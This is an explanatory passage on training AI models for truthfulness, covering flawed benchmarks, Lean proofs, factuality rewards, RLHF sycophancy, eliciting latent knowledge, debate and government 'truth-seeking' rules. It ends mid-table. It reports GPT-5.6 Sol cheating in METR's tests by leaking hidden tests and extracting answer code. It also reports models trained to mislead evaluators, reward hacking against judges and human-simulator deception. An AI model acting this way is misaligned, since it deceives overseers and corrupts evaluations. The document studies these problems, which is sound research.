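OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, so 59.4% overstates the problem for the benchmark as a whole. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full set, which is still a lot because OpenAI had already filtered the benchmark in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

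Memorisation can help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it had apparently learned from the release notes. If such tests were used as a reward, a model could get a higher reward by reproducing the original fix from memory than by writing a different one that worked.

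### A proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In training, the model receives a formal statement with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. It replaces `sorry` with a proof and gets a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it.

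A proof checked by Lean's kernel gives a much stronger guarantee than a matched answer or a passed test. The kernel would reject the crossed-out sixes, and a proof about all whole numbers covers them all, not just a few examples. But somebody first has to translate the theorem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation matches what the theorem's author meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points.) Three plausible translations are, in words:

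- If K is compact and has at least one point, and f is continuous on K, then some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- If K is compact and f is continuous on K, then some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- For every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x).

Only the top version is right. The middle one is false because the empty set is compact but contains no point x, so a model could never prove it and earn the reward. The bottom one is true of every function, continuous or not, because x can be y. A model could prove it in one line and get the full reward without proving anything about maximums. Current systems for automatic translation accept all three as valid.

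Lean's own conventions can also change a statement's meaning. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The absurd-looking claim that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n therefore has a valid proof, with n = 0. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0. These conventions are harmless to people who remember them, but a formula copied from a textbook can look the same in Lean and mean something different.

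Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be false alarms or duplicates, but 398 came with a mechanical proof of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or contradictory assumptions, which make a problem trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

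Some errors were in the original mathematics. One problem gives the general whole-number solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. With n = 1, this makes x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The formula has x and u swapped. A faithful translation into Lean would have kept the mistake.

Software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug let a command called `apply?` report success without ordinary kernel verification. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole that increases their reward.

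Automatic translation can also hide mistakes in the reasoning being checked. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student left out a matrix transpose, so the dimensions didn't match and the Lean statement wouldn't compile. The software revised the statement until it compiled, which silently corrected the student's mistake, and Lean then checked a step the student hadn't written. The average error rate understates this problem, because translation errors are concentrated in the faulty steps that the checker is supposed to catch.

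People can narrow the gap with careful work. *Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 statements that didn't capture the intended mathematics. Humans review every contribution, and contributors test the definitions by adding easy cases with known answers. They also run automated provers on the collection, and when one of these proves or disproves an open problem, the statement usually contains a mistake.

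Formalising a problem sometimes shows that its original wording was incomplete. One Erdős problem is whether a certain kind of formula produces infinitely many numbers free of certain repeated factors. Several attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed conditions that the informal version had left out. Mathematicians often omit such conditions because other mathematicians will understand, but a Lean statement must include them.

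Once a formal statement faithfully captures a question, a proof of it can settle the question for everyone. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection have confirmed a newly announced counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also removes the temptation to adjust the statement to fit the proof.

### Passing without doing the task

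*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names one way verifiable rewards can fail, in which a model finds an incorrect solution that passes the check. This failure can be very large. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, encountered it when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some tasks, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts:

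| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmark results, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, so the exploits probably raised the highest estimate considerably. The lowest estimate is also flawed, because METR can only penalize the cheating it detects. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions may influence how often a model cheats.

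An automatic scorer that recorded only whether the tests passed would have produced the 270-hour figure. In training, the same scorer would give an exploit a reward of 1, and the next update would make similar exploits more likely. Patching exploits works as long as developers find them faster than the model does.

### Does such training help with facts?

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no proof or test suite. The available evidence suggests that training in mathematics and code does not make a model more careful in general.

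In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. They broke each answer into individual claims and checked whether web sources supported them. On average, the sources supported 55.0% of the claims from DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% of those from its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. They supported 51.4% of the claims from Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3% of those from its reasoning counterpart, QwQ 32B.

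QwQ also made more supported claims per answer than its counterpart, so some of its errors may come from saying more. That doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's errors, since it made fewer supported claims and still got a larger share wrong.

The researchers suspect that training aimed at mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the models in each pair may differ in other ways, and all four are now old. A more specific explanation is that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance. Later work also reports the pattern, though often second-hand. For example, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) states that reasoning models hallucinate more severely, but takes this from earlier research.

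Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have this effect. Gui and colleagues changed the reward to penalise unsupported steps, and report less hallucination with no loss of correct answers. So the choice of reward seems to matter more than whether the model was trained to reason.

### Checking claims against documents

Several groups have tried to build a factual checker out of a search engine and a second language model. VeriScore, a widely used method, has a model extract the checkable claims from an answer, searches the web for each one, and has a model judge whether the results support it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made the method practical as a training reward.

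Rewarding only precision, the share of an answer's claims that the sources support, favors short answers, because one safe claim gets the same perfect score as fifty correct ones and is far easier to produce. If the reward also includes a bonus for detail, a model can earn it with facts irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

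They therefore used a reward with three parts. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, its reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count, and another language model acts as the judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three parts. A "win" below means that GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's answer:

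| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The second trained model has the best factual scores, but its win rate shows that its answers are the worst. It reached those scores by adding general statements that were correct but not very relevant.

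Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in this experiment, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with one correct claim out of one earns only 0.5, while an answer with nine out of nine earns 0.9.

The best combination improved on the original model, though a language model did all the judging. The researchers did no human checking, which would have cost about $4 per answer by an earlier estimate. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to the quirks of VeriScore.

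### Learning to say less

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding an answer only if every claim passes heavily penalizes uncertain claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 60% of the time, but one with thirty gets it only 21% of the time. Removing a claim that has an even chance of being wrong doubles the expected reward, while removing one that is certainly right leaves it unchanged.

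The trained model behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. When Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies, training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know" 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training made the model better at leaving out claims it was likely to get wrong, which is useful to someone reading the biography, but it didn't teach the model more facts.

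However, this reward doesn't measure how informative an answer is, and an answer that makes no claims can't contradict a document. The penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the answers useful. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative answers that earned the reward easily. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also treats overly short responses as a degenerate solution that a factuality reward has to guard against. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the problem by rewarding an answer for how many of the relevant facts it covers as well as for accuracy. Instead of live searches, it uses a checklist prepared in advance and tied to what the original model could already state correctly.

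A reward for avoiding contradictions also fails to penalize false claims about things the retrieved documents don't cover. If a model invents a schoolteacher for a minor poet and none of the retrieved pages mentions the poet's schooling, the model loses no reward. Requiring support for each claim would catch the invention, but it would also reject true claims when the search missed the evidence for them.

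Both kinds of checker depend on the sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues define factual correctness as consistency with reliable sources, and describe their reward as a proxy for it. They didn't test what happens when the sources are wrong, but the result follows from the formula. Suppose the poet was born in 1871 and every page the search finds gives 1873. A model that answers 1871 gets 0, and a model that answers 1873 gets 1 and can cite a page for it. A test that uses the same pages would then count a change from 1871 to 1873 as a drop in hallucination. Finding more pages wouldn't necessarily help, because they may all have copied the date from one biography.

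## Human judgement as the measure of truth

For many questions, developers cannot check answers by running a program or consulting trusted documents. They instead ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on those choices, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting reward measures how good an answer looks to a rater, so it measures truth only to the extent that the rater can check the answer.

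### From ratings to a reward

Raters can't score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. It gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores a and b, the standard formula for the probability that a rater chooses the one with score a is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

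Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is safe. One answer is yes, with some plausible reasons, and the other is that nobody can tell without inspecting the welds. The bridge is unsafe, but 60% of the raters, who have never seen it, prefer the confident answer. A reward model that fits their choices will score that answer about 0.41 higher. The 40% who chose the better answer narrow the gap, but the language model still gets more reward for the false one.

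Training can make a model give the answer preferred by this small majority almost every time. Developers usually include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, a lead of d multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by e^(d/β). If β is 0.1, the lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 60. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the confident one then has a probability of about 98%. Real training runs stop short of the optimum but move towards it.

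### Convincing answers that are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers knew the right answers for both tasks but didn't use them in training.

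For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's ratings of arguments about such stories and one based on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

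| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

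Before training on approval, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending another, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more persuasive. Training had made incoherence, a useful warning of error, rarer. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. One passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

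When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. They also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but the probe was hardly better than guessing on the outputs of the models trained for approval.

However, the set-up had serious problems. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that, in the question task, the reward models never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because it couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could raise its reward only by sounding right. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

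The critics then repeated the training with general ratings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about raters who have the relevant facts, but better evidence about raters who lack them, because a reward model without access to the story can only reward how an argument sounds. The raters in the bridge example are in much the same position. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the effect.

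### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The usual explanation is that raters like agreement, reward models learn this preference, and training amplifies it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They took three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy.

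In one test, users described themselves and their opinions, then asked for the model's view. The pretrained models agreed with the user about 72% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples of good replies, the rate was between 80% and 92%. Training on preferences then raised it by 7 points in one model and 2 in another, but did not raise it in the third. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training increased sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

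The other tests also show that sycophancy starts early. When a user objected to a correct answer in maths or medicine, the pretrained models abandoned it 59% to 78% of the time, more often than at any later stage of training. Next-word prediction probably causes this, because in ordinary text a paragraph that begins with somebody's opinions usually continues with similar ones, and an apology often follows a firm correction.

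One model, OLMo 3, had its largest late rise in agreement with users' opinions after preference training. The rate went from 81.8% to 93.5% during a stage that used automatically checkable rewards, so replacing raters with a checker doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to agree with users. Human ratings may also contribute more to this tendency than these figures suggest, because developers often take their examples of good replies from older chatbots that learned from human ratings.

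*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why preference training has mixed effects. It proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers accept a user's false premise. If 50% of its highest-scoring answers do so, training will raise the rate, but if only 20% do, training should lower it. Developers can compare these rates before training, and the paper reports that the comparison predicted whether models became more or less sycophantic.

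Another approach is to change the reward. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score can't distinguish a model that drops a correct answer under pressure from one that ignores the evidence it was given. A model rewarded only for sticking to its answer may also stick to its mistakes. Their reward has separate parts for resisting pressure, following the supplied evidence, staying consistent, not agreeing automatically and being factually correct. It reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried. But scoring factual correctness requires knowing which answers are correct, which is the information that human ratings were supposed to supply.

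### The diamond and the camera

Raters who had plenty of time, saw all the available evidence and were not swayed by flattery would still be wrong if that evidence had been faked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, turned this case into a research problem, usually called ELK.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's doors, locks and other machinery, and a camera shows the owner what is inside. The system contains a model called the predictor, which predicts what the camera would show if the system took a given series of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage would look good to the owner, with the diamond still on its stand.

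Some of those actions keep thieves out, but others let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted footage looks equally good in both cases, so the search is no more likely to choose the plan that protects the diamond. But to predict the footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow, so it probably contains the information that the diamond is gone, even though its output doesn't show this.

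To get the information out, the owner could train another network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the right answers for cases they are sure about, and the reporter is trained to match those answers. The owner hopes to get a *direct translator*, a reporter that finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond and bases its answers on that. But training could produce a *human simulator*, which works out what the camera will show and predicts what a person who saw that footage would conclude.

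| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an empty stand | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, where the person is wrong. If the training data leave out such cases, both reporters get a perfect score and the owner can't tell which one she has. If a few are included with the wrong label, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if 20 of 10,000 training cases fooled the people labelling them, the direct translator would match 99.8% of the labels and the human simulator would match them all.

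More cameras and better-trained labellers would move some cases from the last row into the one above, but others would remain, because a sufficiently capable search could find actions that fool the new sensors too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* states the problem more formally. The predictor and the person each have a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities. The person's net includes the diamond and the camera image. The predictor's net might have no variable that corresponds neatly to a diamond, only the positions of many atoms. Direct translation converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The human simulator converts only the observations, such as the camera image, and infers the rest as the person would.

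Other reporters would also answer all the training questions correctly. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that a reporter could learn to reason for itself in many ways that do this but give different answers to other questions. Similarly, in contrast-consistent search (CCS), a great many sets of answers have the same loss.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a person who trains a chatbot on a list of questions and answers. If the list contains mistakes, the chatbot learns to say what the person believes. If it contains none, "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" fit the list equally well, so the training favours neither.

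### Ruling out the human simulator

One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions, which seems much more complicated than looking up one fact inside the predictor. If so, a strong enough penalty would select the direct translator.

A very complicated predictor is a counterexample to penalising complex reporters. The human simulator's size depends mainly on how complicated people are, so it stays roughly the same as predictors improve. The direct translator may need to grow, because it must connect the person's idea of a diamond to an ever larger and stranger model of the world. Suppose the simulator always takes 10 million bits to describe, while the translator takes 1 million for today's predictor and 50 million for a future one. The penalty would then select the translator today and the simulator later, when people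 would be less able to notice the change. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, since translating from a huge predictor could also take longer than imitating a person.

A second remedy is to require consistency. The owner could ask the reporter hundreds of related questions, such as whether the door opened, whether the stand still bears any weight and whether anything is blocking the camera, and penalise contradictions. A reporter that made up each false answer separately would soon contradict itself.

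But a human simulator's answers all describe the world as a deceived person would imagine it, in which the diamond is on its stand, the door stayed shut and the camera works, so they are consistent with each other. If the simulated person contradicted himself, training against contradictions would make the model simulate a more careful person who was watching the same false footage. The isolation objection to coherentism applies here too, and it also explains why extra constraints on CCS fail to eliminate Alice.

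Christiano and colleagues also suggested testing a reporter on many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it should work with almost any predictor, whereas a direct translator should work only with the one whose internal code it has learned. The owner could penalise reporters that work with too many predictors. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a reporter that first tests whether the predictor behaves as expected. It could simulate a human when its own predictor passes the test and produce nonsense for any other, so it would look as specialised as a direct translator.

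Some entrants in the competition proposed checking whether the reporter helps with other tasks that involve predicting people, assuming that only a human simulator would help. The organisers replied that the simulator could be scrambled so that it was useless for those tasks, and that unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Training wouldn't necessarily produce such a reporter, but the proposed objective doesn't rule it out.

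Later progress has been mostly experimental. CCS and the truth probes that followed are attempts to build a reporter for language models. When a probe gave Alice's wrong answers instead of the right ones, it behaved much as a human simulator would. The Alignment Research Center turned to a narrower problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require translation. The predictor normally predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond is there, but on the day of the theft it does so because of the screen. A program that detected the unusual cause could raise an alarm without identifying what was wrong. The worst-case version of ELK remains unsolved. Its goal is to extract what the predictor represents, rather than the truth itself, so it is closely related to training for honesty.

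### Debate as help for the judge

Developers could help the human judge instead of looking inside the model. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and rewarding the one the judge believes.

They hoped that it would be easier to refute a lie than to tell one. Suppose one system presents a long technical argument that the bridge is safe. The judge couldn't evaluate all of it, but the opponent could point to a single photograph of a cracked weld, and the judge need only look at the photograph. If debaters expect their opponents to expose false claims, the best way to win is to make true ones. (Debate without a judge is one of the methods that Qiu and colleagues analyse as coherence optimisation. The judge adds a verdict from outside.)

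Debate could also help with the vault if the honest debater knew about the screen and could show the judge some visible sign of it. If the fake left no sign that a person could recognise, the judge would have no way to choose between the two opposing claims.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges have been less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors with human consultants happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

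But in many of these experiments the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge quotations from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when judges could see the text, and that a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others found smaller gains from debate in mathematics, code and logic. Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen also makes consultancy look worse than it is.

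### Which judges debate helps

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, rather than about a text hidden from the judges. They selected judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

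Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but random guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the judges were still unreliable afterward. When the researchers asked about a different aspect of the same topic, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, although a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Groups of human judges using weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

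AI judges started from a much higher level and gained less. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help either. When copies of the same model deliberated, a minority judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a minority judge with the wrong answer was to adopt it. The reverse was true in groups of different models. This fits philosophers' finding that agreement among witnesses is stronger evidence when the witnesses are independent.

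Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps an AI judge. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

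| Problems | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The bottom two results are indistinguishable from no effect. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. In the other pairs, the critic was better and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

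Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moves people towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right. A dishonest debater could also make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that the opponent can't locate the flaw. Theorists have designed more elaborate protocols to prevent this, but the experiments described here didn't test them.

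### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge but did not train the debaters to win. Training is a harder test because it gives a model many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind, with a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. They chose mathematics so that they could check separately whether answers were correct, and they did not use the correct answers to calculate the reward.

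The model learned to play two roles. As Alice it solved a problem, and as Bob it criticised Alice's solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The comparison runs had no Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% in a run that used the answer key. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

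Bob could mislead the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured longer criticisms, so Bob's grew until he won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they warn that a short criticism may leave out something the judge needs. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Alice learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, but adding a round in which she could answer Bob offset this.

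These results are encouraging for debate, but they concern mathematics, where a critic can point to an error and a judge can check it. It is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to disputed questions in history or economics.

### Companies and governments as judges

Somebody also has to choose the judges and tell them what to look for. In practice, the developer does this, sometimes with input from a customer or a government.

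Elon Musk said in 2023 that he wanted to build "a maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI, the company he founded that year, made this the aim of its chatbot, Grok. He argues that training a model to avoid offending people teaches it to lie, which becomes dangerous as models grow more powerful. In 2025 he proposed using Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, correcting errors and filling gaps, and then training the next model on the result. Supporters can point out that next-word training reproduces popular misconceptions, so a corpus with fewer errors should produce a more truthful model.

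Critics ask who would decide what counts as an error. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before it answered a controversial question. xAI explained that when someone asked the model for its opinion, it had looked up what the company or Musk might have said to align itself with them. Apparently nobody had intended this behaviour, and xAI changed the model's instructions. The behaviour is close to what a human simulator does, with Musk in place of the person watching the camera.

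President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

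Despite this wording, a vendor doesn't have to show that its model's answers are true. It has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes training methods, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency may ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, the training steps that affect accuracy, or the results of tests for political bias, but it should avoid demanding the model's parameters where it can. Contracts should allow the agency to terminate them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring,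 describes the duties as transparency, documentation and disclosure. Kraus's *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) also presents them as transparency requirements. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was telling its contracting staff that agencies must enforce both principles.

The administration argues that officials need tools they can trust. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the budget director, Russell Vought, described the directive as "increasing trust" in AI. The executive order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Supporters can also argue that any buyer may set terms for what it buys, that companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else, and that the guidance calls for vendors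 to explain their methods without dictating particular answers.

Critics object that the government is defining truth to suit its politics. The order treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, although researchers study both and disagree about how far they explain particular outcomes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the order uses federal contracts to press companies into adopting the administration's views, and that companies might abandon work that makes their models less biased and more accurate. A developer that wants to keep a large customer may also steer its models away from what officials are likely to dislike, even without being asked.

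The guidance relies on agency staff to notice and report untruthful outputs. It contains no test of truthfulness and no minimum score, so in practice a violation is an answer that looks false to someone in the agency.

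## Scoring confidence: rewards for calibrated answers and for "I don't know"

William James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), distinguished the duty to know the truth from the duty to avoid error, which people tend to treat as one. A person could fully satisfy either duty alone, by believing everything or by believing nothing, so any sensible policy has to trade one against the other. James was arguing against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of every battle so that nobody gets hurt.

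Anyone who scores a language model has to make the same trade. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, while a model that always guesses gets more answers right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a real example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, the better model depends on what a wrong answer costs:

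| Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
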